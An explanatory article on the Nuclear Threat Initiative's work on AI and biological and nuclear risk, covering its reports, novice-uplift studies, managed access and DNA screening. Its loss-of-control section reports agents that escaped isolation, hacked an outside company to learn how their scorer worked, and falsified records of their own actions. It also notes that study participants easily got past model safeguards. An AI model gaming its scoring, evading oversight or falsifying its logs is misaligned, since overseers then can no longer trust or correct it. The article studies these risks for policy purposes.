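# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk

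## NTI and the ways AI could cause a catastrophe

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan organisation in Washington, D.C., that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes. It has no authority over any weapon or laboratory. Its *Our Impact* page describes its method as working with partners "to design, test, and scale" solutions. In practice, this means bringing experts together, paying for studies and trials, and finding a government, an industry or a new institution to take over the result. Since 2023, NTI has made artificial intelligence part of both its biological and its nuclear work. Experts on AI risk disagree about whether the main danger is what people will do with AI systems or what the systems may do themselves. An organisation that proposes safeguards has to take some view on this, stated or not, because a safeguard against a malicious person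 may do nothing about an AI system that malfunctions or disobeys instructions.

### History and method

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, took up the issue of nuclear weapons in 2000, after watching a television report on how many remained a decade after the Cold War. According to NTI's (2026) statement on his death, he contacted Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and Charles Curtis, a former deputy secretary of energy, and the three launched NTI in 2001. Nunn was already a namesake of the Nunn–Lugar programme, a government programme that, by NTI's account, helped Russia and the former Soviet republics secure and destroy surplus nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for more than 20 years. It was not at all clear that a private body could add much, and NTI (2021) mentions a six-month "scoping study" of this question before the launch.

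Nunn ran NTI until 2017, and Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, ran it from then until 2025. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the army, became chief executive on 17 November 2025. Nunn, Turner and Moniz were co-chairs when NTI (2025) announced her appointment. Turner died in May 2026, and the board has elected Ray Rothrock, a business and technology leader, to succeed Nunn as chair. Rothrock is also a donor, and Wormuth thanks him and Meredith Rothrock in the 2025 annual report (NTI, 2026), along with the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

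An international fuel bank is the most complete example of the method. Power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, but a country that builds a plant to enrich its own fuel also gains much of what it needs to make bomb material. A reserve that countries can draw on if their fuel supply fails weakens the case for building such plants. The investor Warren Buffett put up $50 million for the idea through NTI, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened the bank in Kazakhstan in 2017, as NTI recounted when Buffett died in late 2026. The agency now runs the bank.

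NTI's biological work followed a similar course well before AI came into it. In an essay for its 25th anniversary, NTI (2026) traces this work to 2004, when it funded a US National Academies study, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The study named seven categories of "experiments of concern" that deserved careful review before they began. These categories informed later US policy on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. By 2018, the tools for reading, writing and editing DNA had become much more widely available. NTI then launched its Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, on the premise that no single actor could manage the risk. The initiative produced a compact among research funders to identify proposals that need extra safety review, and commitments from scientific publishers to screen risky findings before release. It also led to the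 Common Mechanism, a tool that makers of synthetic DNA use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now distributes the tool.

All of these measures place a check at a step people have to go through, whether a grant application, a journal submission or a DNA order. They can catch carelessness as well as malice, but most of them assume that a human is running the project. Of the three products of the 2018 initiative, only the check on DNA orders would work in much the same way if an AI system placed the order by itself, because the danger of a sequence does not depend on who orders it.

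### How AI entered the organisation

NTI's biosecurity team, NTI | bio, was the first part of the organisation to take up AI. Its 2023 report on AI and the life sciences proposed an international expert forum, which NTI now runs as the AIxBio Global Forum ("AIxBio" is its shorthand for AI capabilities that help people engineer living systems). In 2025 NTI added a separate programme, FutureSafe, under Dimitri Kusnezov, a theoretical physicist who had been the science and technology chief at the US Department of Homeland Security until that January. According to NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe*, governments drove earlier technological upheavals in security, but commercial companies dominate this one, so the programme would have to work with them.

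FutureSafe took on the nuclear work, which covers the risks and opportunities of AI in the modernisation of nuclear weapons, and new AI tools for detecting proliferation and verifying agreements. Its first report, in November 2025, covered AI in nuclear weapons systems. NTI | bio kept the biological work. Jaime Yassif led NTI | bio when FutureSafe began, and Jake Jordan, who according to NTI (2026) rejoined the organisation in March 2026, leads it now.

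NTI tends to describe people as the source of danger. Its *AI & Tech* page describes emerging technologies as "empowering broader and more diverse actors", from non-state groups to individuals, and its biological project aims to prevent "misuse of AI-enabled tools". Jordan's anniversary essay adds accidental release to deliberate misuse. FutureSafe's launch announcement refers more broadly to both intended and unintended consequences. NTI also plans to use AI agents itself to measure nuclear and biological risk in real time, which would make it another institution that depends on the output of such systems.

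### Four causes of catastrophe

**Misuse** is harm that a person intends and that AI makes easier to cause or more severe. For example, someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training might ask a chatbot why a virus will not grow and get a good answer. How close current systems are to giving that kind of help is disputed. NTI cites a benchmarking exercise of April 2025 in which AI outperformed 94% of PhD-level virologists. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, warns in *Converging Risks* (2026) that a high score on virology questions does not necessarily show that a model can help a user carry out harmful work. Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but a higher score on the same kind of test would not answer this warning, because it concerns what the test measures.

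An **accident** is unintended harm from work done with AI. For example, a team developing a gene therapy might use a biodesign tool, an AI model that designs biological molecules or systems, to alter a harmless virus. If the new version spreads between people more easily than the tool predicted, it could infect a technician, who then carries it out of the laboratory. Laboratories had accidents long before AI, but AI could increase the number of people doing such work and how far their designs stray from anything biologists already understand.

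**System failure** is also unintended, but the harm comes from an institution relying on an AI whose output is wrong, manipulated or too fast to check. For example, a military warning centre might use a model to interpret its sensors, and the model might report a missile attack that is not happening. The officers on duty would have a few minutes to respond, and because the model had been right for years, they would pass the warning up. The chain would have people at every step, but they would approve the false warning. FAS discusses this tendency as automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it usually performs well, even though it still fails too often to deserve that trust.

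**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It presupposes misalignment, which means that the system's behaviour or aims differ from what its developers or users want. In a limited example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

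The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have broken in mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their assignment. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR evaluated.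 OpenAI did not know about the hack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Some of these figures are rough because METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable, but the outline is clear enough. Nobody asked for the attack, so it was not misuse, nor was it simply a case of somebody trusting a wrong answer from the agents. It is less certain whether it counts as loss of control in the full sense. OpenAI failed to stop the agents because it had not noticed them, which differs from being unable to stop them. A loss-of-control catastrophe would require systems that people could not shut down even after discovering what they were doing, and that could reach something much more dangerous than a company's servers.

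### AI as a source of risk in its own right

People often call AI a source of risk "in its own right", a phrase that has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense covers system failure, meaning harm that nobody wants and that would not have happened without the AI, although the AI has no aim that conflicts with anyone's. The AI is a bad instrument in an important place, and the remedies are those that engineers and armed forces already use for such instruments: adding a second source of information, allowing more time for the decision, or leaving the instrument out.

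The strong sense is loss of control, where a system acts against what people want and continues despite their efforts to stop it. The ordinary remedies become less dependable because the system can interfere with them. An officer who doubts a warning model can check it against radar, which the model will not tamper with. By contrast, the agents in July were trying to alter the records that a supervisor would have read.

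Misuse and accident fit neither sense very well, because in both, AI enlarges a danger that people with laboratories or weapons already posed. Some cases are mixed. An enemy who feeds false data to a warning model intends some harm, though probably not a nuclear war. It makes sense to count that as system failure, because the institution's reliance on the model turns the deception into a catastrophe.

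Three questions help to identify which kind of AI catastrophe any NTI document addresses: whose intention causes the harm, where the safeguard is applied, and whether the harm could still happen if every user meant well.

| Cause | Whose intention causes the harm? | Where would a safeguard sit? | Possible if every user meant well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user's | Access to the AI; suppliers of DNA and other materials | No |
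| Accident | Nobody's | The laboratory; review before work begins | Yes |
| System failure | Nobody's, or an adversary who wanted something smaller | The institution's procedures for checking and deciding | Yes |
| Loss of control | No person's; the AI's behaviour departs from what people want | The AI's training, containment and monitoring | Yes |

The question about well-meaning users is the most useful for telling the cases apart. Managed access, which gives people use of a model according to its risk and their legitimacy, is a sensible answer to misuse. But it does not stop a fully vetted scientist from having an accident, or a general with every clearance from believing a false alarm. In July the users were OpenAI's own researchers, and vetting them would have changed nothing. The question about the safeguard's place then distinguishes system failure from loss of control, since a document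 may warn of AI escaping human control yet recommend only better procedures for the humans.

### Disagreement among security organisations

Other organisations with much the same background as NTI face the same choice, and they do not all make it the same way. *Converging Risks*, which FAS published in May 2026 after workshops with more than 300 participants, sorts the debate into three perspectives. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work. FAS advises policymakers to ask who or what any proposal treats as the relevant actor, and the answer differs among the three perspectives.

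Those who see AI as a "mirage" think the technology is overhyped and the only actors are humans and their institutions. On this view, the harm comes from fraud, wasted capital and systems that officials deploy before they work. The "normal technology" view takes AI to be powerful as steam and electricity were. The actor is a person or organisation working with AI, and the risks include automation bias, tools that fail outside the pilot project, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to less skilled people. In the terms used above, these are system failure and misuse. The "autonomous power" view holds that AI may itself become an actor, which makes loss of control the central problem. Its supporters point to the speed of progress, above all in software engineering, and to the theoretical argument that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being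 switched off.

FAS does not decide which of the three views is right. In discussing global risk, it largely sets aside the mirage view and works with the other two. It says the choice matters because, if AI may become an actor, "ordinary misuse frameworks start to look incomplete".

The July incident came two months later and does not settle which view is right. Supporters of the autonomous-power view can fairly say that the agents attacked a company just to get a passing score, which is close to what the theoretical argument predicts. But FAS had already listed systems "with limited autonomy evading human oversight" among the worries that the normal-technology camp can share, and that description also fits the agents. The incident is harder to reconcile with the mirage view, in which AI never acts on its own.

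FAS has since shifted its emphasis. In *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, a short post FAS published in August 2026, Angela Kellett writes that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" and instead changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing ones. This is a natural view for an organisation that grew up around nuclear weapons, and it describes misuse and accidents well, including false alarms in warning centres, which are older than AI. It is much less useful for understanding a system that its operators cannot stop, because such a system could try to deceive them, which no bomb or virus has done.

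## The 2023 report on AI and the life sciences

In October 2023, NTI | bio set out its view of AI in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023). Sarah Carter is a science policy consultant, and Nicole Wheeler works on microbial genomics and machine learning at the University of Birmingham. The other three authors, Sabrina Chwalek, Christopher Isaac and Jaime Yassif, worked for NTI. NTI launched the report in London alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit. In the press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, Yassif welcomed the summit's agenda and an executive order on AI that the Biden administration had issued that day.

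The authors interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biotechnology and related fields, and discussed preliminary findings with them and others at a virtual workshop in August 2023. Participants came from universities, government bodies and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. The authors did not seek a consensus, and the recommendations are theirs alone. Most findings therefore describe what "many", "some" or "a few" experts believed, without a count. Controlled experiments that could test these beliefs were done later.

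### Three kinds of tool

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can gather published information, explain it in plain language, and suggest what to try when an experiment fails. Carter and colleagues expected them to be most helpful to people with little training. A malicious novice could learn which pathogens are dangerous and where to find equipment or firms that do laboratory work for hire. Someone trained in a related field could also benefit, and would be better able to spot wrong answers. But a novice would still need money, a laboratory, materials and tacit knowledge, which comes from doing laboratory work. Chatbots also make convincing false statements, which a novice might not notice.

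Nearly all the interviewees thought a malicious person could get information from a chatbot on how to cause harm with a biological agent. They disagreed about whether this would matter. Some argued that a search engine, or a video of somebody doing the work, already offered much the same information. Others thought a chatbot would be a real help because it could draw scattered material together and answer follow-up questions. Much of the disagreement was about how well a machine can teach practical laboratory work and how much of that skill an attacker needs.

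Biodesign tools were a different case because their users were mostly specialists. The tools for designing proteins were the most advanced, and experts said that 20 to 50% of designs worked in the tasks these tools did best. Some interviewees thought that biodesign tools could produce toxins, and later pathogens, more harmful than anything in nature. The obstacles were scarce data, the expertise required, and the labour of testing many candidates. Traits such as transmissibility are especially hard to predict because they depend on many genes and on the people a virus infects. Early in the pandemic, scientists had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 but could not work out from it how the virus would spread.

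Carter and colleagues showed the contrast in a graph adapted from the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, in which chatbots increase the number of people who could cause harm and biodesign tools increase the greatest harm anyone could cause. They expected the two to merge in time, with a chatbot running a biodesign tool for a user who could not run it alone.

Automated science means using AI for one or more steps of research, from reading the literature to directing laboratory robots. It could let a team test far more designs, which would suit a large programme such as a state's weapons effort. AI had already automated some chemistry from start to finish, but living materials were harder for robots to handle. Few interviewees worried about automated science tools.

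### A layered defence

Carter and colleagues proposed layers of defence, each of which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, because they did not expect any one measure to stop everybody. They focused mostly on safeguards for the AI models, where they thought new solutions were most needed. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions, and can ask biosecurity experts to try to get dangerous answers from it before release, which is called red-teaming. It can also keep the model on its own computers, so that users send questions and receive answers without having a copy. These safeguards depend largely on the developer keeping control of the model, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its protections.

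This was difficult for biodesign tools. Academics build many of them and share them openly, partly because sharing is the norm in scientific publishing, and a university group may lack the means to run a controlled service. Restricting computing power also looked unpromising, since people can train many of these tools on modest machines. Testing was difficult too, because checking that a model does not reveal dangerous knowledge requires someone to list that knowledge, and the list would be useful to an attacker.

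Another layer of safeguards applies when a digital design is turned into physical DNA. Commercial suppliers build DNA to order. In DNA synthesis screening, a supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, before shipping the order. US guidance had recommended both checks since 2010, but in 2023 no country required them.

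AI can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a very different sequence, so screening that compares sequences may miss it. Many interviewees saw this as a near-term risk. Some called for new screening software that predicts what a sequence would do. Several also wanted other suppliers, such as contract research firms and remotely operated "cloud labs", to check their customers. A central body could issue credentials for this purpose, which would also make it possible to spot customers with a worrying pattern of purchases.

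Pandemic preparedness is the remaining layer. Faster detection and vaccine development help even when nobody foresaw the danger, and they help equally against attacks, laboratory leaks and natural outbreaks.

Six recommendations came out of this, addressed to rather different people:

| Recommendation | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|
| Set up an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for models | AI developers in industry and academia; biosecurity experts in government and civil society |
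| Make national governance of these tools faster and more adaptable | National governments |
| Put existing safeguards into wide use | AI developers, with governments and biosecurity organisations helping to spread them |
| Research safeguards whose value is still uncertain | AI developers working with biosecurity experts; funders and publishers on questions of openness |
| Strengthen checks between digital design and physical biology | Makers of screening tools; governments and international bodies, including through legal requirements |
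| Use AI to improve pandemic preparedness | Governments, development banks and other funders |

Unusually, Carter and colleagues advised governments to allow for failure by trying several approaches at once, with expiry dates, and dropping those that did not work. They described the kinds of members the forum should have but did not say who should found it.

### Whose intention causes the harm

In the report's summary, Carter and colleagues wrote that AI tools could be "accidentally or deliberately misused". Most of what accidental misuse could cover is better classed as accidents, but they never described an accident in detail. Their detailed scenarios involve a malicious person or group, and the section on biosecurity risks opens with AI that may "empower malicious actors". The box on the difficulties of pathogen engineering covers those an attacker would face.

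Two passages fall outside this pattern because they concern system failure, though neither connects it to a biological catastrophe. Some interviewees feared that scientists would trust automated tools blindly, because most users do not understand how they work. A few also warned that a mistake by an AI model used in public health could damage people's health and their confidence in the authorities. Carter and colleagues called for human oversight of this use.

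Carter and colleagues described only one scenario in which an AI system acts on its own. The few interviewees who worried about automated science pointed to ChaosGPT, a program built on a language model that somebody had set up to try to destroy humanity. They thought a similar system could someday misuse biology by using biodesign tools and hiring outside laboratories. A person would not direct each step but would have given the system its aim, so this would be a delegated form of misuse. Carter and colleagues did not describe an AI system that develops a harmful aim nobody gave it, or one that people try and fail to stop.

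The three questions used to sort NTI's documents are fairly easy to answer for this report. The harm it addresses comes from users who intend it. The safeguards apply mainly to model access and to suppliers, which suits that cause well. Accidents could still happen if every user meant well, and apart from pandemic preparedness, the recommendations would do little about them. Red-teaming, as Carter and colleagues used the term, tests whether a model will give a person dangerous information, but not what an AI agent would do if left to work unsupervised.

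That was a defensible emphasis in 2023. Language models then tended to lose track of long plans, and only parts of laboratory work with living things could be automated. Both limits have since loosened. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sustained a long, complicated effort with little trouble. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), described three validation experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model. Assembling DNA is a long way from producing a pathogen, but the ChaosGPT scenario, in which someone delegates an attack to an AI system, is less far-fetched than it was. Screening of DNA orders would still be an obstacle, as would customer checks, unless the system could pass for a legitimate buyer. Model refusals would offer little protection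 if the system's owner had started from an open model and removed them.

### How much chatbots help a novice

The first controlled studies supported the sceptics among the interviewees. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over using the internet alone. They also cite an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability.

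In 2023, academics told Carter and colleagues that chatbots became imprecise when an expert asked something technically difficult. About 18 months later, this no longer held for the kind of question in the Virology Capabilities Test. This is the April 2025 test that NTI cites, in which AI outperformed 94% of virologists. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and many of which include images. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the correct ones, which helps to explain why everybody's scores are low. The leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists answering questions within their own specialities, with the internet but no AI, got 22.1%.

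The test's design supports FAS's warning against treating such scores as a sign of real-world danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test also gives the model expertly worded questions, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask. Measuring whether people benefit from using a model requires a study with human participants.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this for work on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience but little experience of complex biological experiments, were each assigned to one condition. They worked on eight sets of tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without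 AI to just over 17% with it. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, which is somewhat higher than the ratio of the two percentages. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%.

The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. AI gave no benefit in one design task, for which the organisers had given participants the key scientific paper. Part of what AI usually provides may therefore be help in finding the right source, as the sceptics of 2023 supposed, although mistakes in running the task make it weak evidence. The most worrying result for NTI's first layer of defence is that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

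None of these people did any laboratory work. The best evidence on that comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory. They used a harmless virus for tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with access to leading AI models and the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

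The trial does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of around 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial counts against a very large effect from the models of that summer, but it is compatible with a modest one.

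It is hard to tell whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. They also switched off safety filters that would have made the models less useful. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now well over a year old.

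*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, 2026) reanalysed the trial using the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. It suggests that bad advice from the AI helps explain the result, which had seemed to show that the novices were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, as many of NTI's interviewees expected. On one important task, the original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that most had then failed at the lab work. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had received bad advice from the AI.

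This affects how long the barrier will last. Carter and colleagues listed false answers and a lack of laboratory skill as separate obstacles for novices, and improving the models removes only the first. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, but nobody has yet shown that novices using those models would finish more often. For models of mid-2025, the trial seems to support the sceptics' conclusion about chatbots better than it supports their reason for it.

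Some of the same researchers, Jia, Bostock and Mak, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), written with other colleagues. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. The five people who completed the trial's core tasks with only the internet lend this some support, although 71 others did not complete them. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Jia and Mak work, also had a part in the reanalysis, the computer study and the virology test, so these pieces of evidence are less independent than they look.

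Novices may not be the people most likely to misuse a chatbot. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 five cases of scientists using its Claude model for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such users already have the laboratory skill that the trial's participants lacked. But a good deal of legitimate research could also support biological weapons, so a developer that sorts users by their intentions will constantly face scientists' questions without being able to tell from the questions alone why they were asked.

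### Viruses designed with AI

When NTI published its report, experts were unsure whether or when biodesign tools could produce reliable designs for anything as complex as a pathogen. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published work on viruses whose whole genomes AI had written, which partly answered the question. Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that they started from a known virus that infects only bacteria and used two models trained on the genomes of more than two million other such viruses. The models produced nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked and killed *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to the original virus. The researchers therefore hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

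This shows that AI can write a complete, working genome for a simple virus, but not that it can design one that infects people. Chan and colleagues found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. They also cite research suggesting that the working designs stay fairly close to known viruses. The rest of the 2023 assessment also holds up. About 95% of the designs failed, so someone had to build and test them, and the people who did were specialists. The novices in the trial could not have done any of this.

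The researchers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, whose commentary Kovac quotes, called this commendable but said that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. Another group had tried such training on Evo 2, a genome model whose makers took the same precaution. Chan and colleagues report that the group recovered a modest ability on one task concerning a human virus, and they conclude that filtering the data is not enough alone. Many of NTI's interviewees had been sceptical of controlling data because so much of it is already public.

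In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) called for a layered system of defence, which NTI had recommended three years earlier. Some of those layers are still weaker than others. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and the tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to obtain than the rest. Refusals and access controls offer very little protection when anyone can download and alter a tool. Preventing misuse of such tools therefore depends mostly on the companies that make DNA. When Carter and colleagues wrote, those companies' software could detect a dangerous order only if it resembled a sequence already on file.

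## The AIxBio Global Forum and the safeguards it develops

In the end, NTI founded the forum itself. It presented a white paper on the idea at an expert meeting, where NTI says participants supported the plan and advised on how to run it. More than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers attended the forum's first meeting in 2024. The forum still has about that many members, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page. Members who chose to be listed there include people from Google DeepMind, RAND, Twist Bioscience and Tianjin University, and from institutions in Nigeria, India, Jordan and Singapore. One works for Sentinel Bio, which also paid for NTI's managed access framework.

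Three working groups do much of the technical work. One develops safeguards for biodesign tools, and another tracks new capabilities and their risks. The third, which began in summer 2026, compares how evaluators test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. The groups report to the full forum, which can publish analyses, statements and recommendations. The forum has no other powers, so companies and governments can ignore its advice.

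### The statement of July 2025

More than 35 experts, by NTI's count, had signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) when it was published. They included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. NTI kept the list open, and it has since grown to 43 signatories.

Most of the statement concerns misuse. The signatories warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology, increase the harm they could do, and weaken defences such as outbreak detection and DNA screening. The worst case they described was a sophisticated attacker using AI to design, make and release something more dangerous than any natural pathogen. They thought such misuse could be feasible "within the next few years" without sufficient safeguards. They also mentioned accidental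 release at the start, but did not develop an example of it.

In one sentence, the signatories go further than anything in the 2023 report, warning that AI agents built for science "may pursue scientific advances in unexpected ways" and so raise the risks without anyone intending it. This is close to misalignment, because the risk comes from how the agent goes about its task. It falls short of loss of control, because the signatories present careful oversight as the remedy and do not suggest that an agent might resist it.

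The signatories asked governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop safeguards and rules together. NTI added more specific requests in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, and life-science funders to consider safety and security when awarding grants. It also asked governments to spread good practice, as it emerges, through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. None of these requests deals specifically with AI agents or is addressed to AI companies, which the statement includes only in its general appeal to industry.

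### Managed access

NTI first proposed a written framework for managed access in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024). Sarah Carter, the lead author of the 2023 report, and Greg Butchello of NTI then wrote one, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It sorts tools into four levels of risk and distinguishes two ways of providing them. A developer can give users the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or keep the model and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API).

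| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
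| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Using an API lowers the requirement by one level because the developer can still watch for unusual patterns of use and keep its safeguards in place.

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if they have a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. Showing a reason for access requires more evidence, so the developer might check a government identity document or hold a video call, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would also check grant papers or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA makers apply to their riskiest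 orders, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody builds it.

The checks are also meant to be fair, but that may be hard to achieve. Several interviewees warned Carter and Butchello that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms because small university groups may lack the staff for the stricter checks. However, a platform run by the US government could put off foreign scientists.

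A few interviewees said that an API with basic user checks could also make chatbots and other automated programs less likely to get access to a tool. This would provide some protection against an AI system acting alone, although an agent using an approved user's account would probably still get access.

The framework can be criticized for being voluntary and unable to recall a model that is already public. Carter and Butchello accept the second point, saying that some version of an openly released model will probably always be available, so they focus on influencing future models. They recommend that developers consider the risk level before training and that funders offer low-cost computing to those who manage access properly. These measures seem unlikely to overcome the habit of open release. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, one of NTI's regular surveys of the field, Teran (2026) notes that the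 University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software in December 2025.

Raj Panjabi thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers that would lead to action before a crisis. The case for checking users is stronger. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) also proposes tiered checks, because filters on a model's output work badly when nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. But user checks also require somebody to control the tool.

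Some developers are moving in the direction NTI wants, but it is hard to say how much its proposal influenced them, because Carter and Butchello based it partly on what some were already doing. Google DeepMind offered a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, to anyone through an API, but gave the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, had already promised a managed platform for its own AI tools. In April 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, through a trusted-access programme.

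Access controls can also fail. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, only to vetted partners, and Teran notes reports of unauthorised access within days.

### Proteins that screening missed

In 2023, NTI's interviewees feared that AI-designed proteins could get past DNA screening. Two years later, a team led from Microsoft tested this. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screening software missed thousands of AI-redesigned variants of harmful proteins. The team worked with four commercial DNA makers to test the software and develop fixes.

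In NTI's September 2026 anniversary essay, Jake Jordan, the head of NTI | bio, writes that the repair raised detection to 72% of the variants on average, and to 97% of those most likely to work as the original protein does. The higher figure matters more for safety, because a variant that does not work poses little threat. About 3% of the variants most likely to work still escaped detection. GlobalSpec points out that the sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality.

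The study is good evidence that the interviewees' fear was justified, and that screening companies can respond once someone shows them the gap. But the repaired software has only been tested against the kind of designs the team produced, so it may miss other kinds. NTI's answer is to give DNA makers information beyond the sequence itself.

### A signed record of the design

Lattice Automation and NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a record that would accompany a design from the design software to the DNA maker. Each time a user changes the sequence, the software records what changed, when, who changed it and with which tool. When the user exports the design, the software adds a checksum to the record. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so any later change to the file would produce a different code. The software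 then encrypts or signs the record with a digital key so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

The customer orders the DNA as usual. If the DNA maker cannot tell what the sequence might do, it asks for the record, decrypts it or verifies its signature, and recalculates the checksum from the file it received. If the checksums differ, the record belongs to a different version of the design and the DNA maker rejects it. If they match, the DNA maker can review the earlier versions to see how the customer arrived at the final one.

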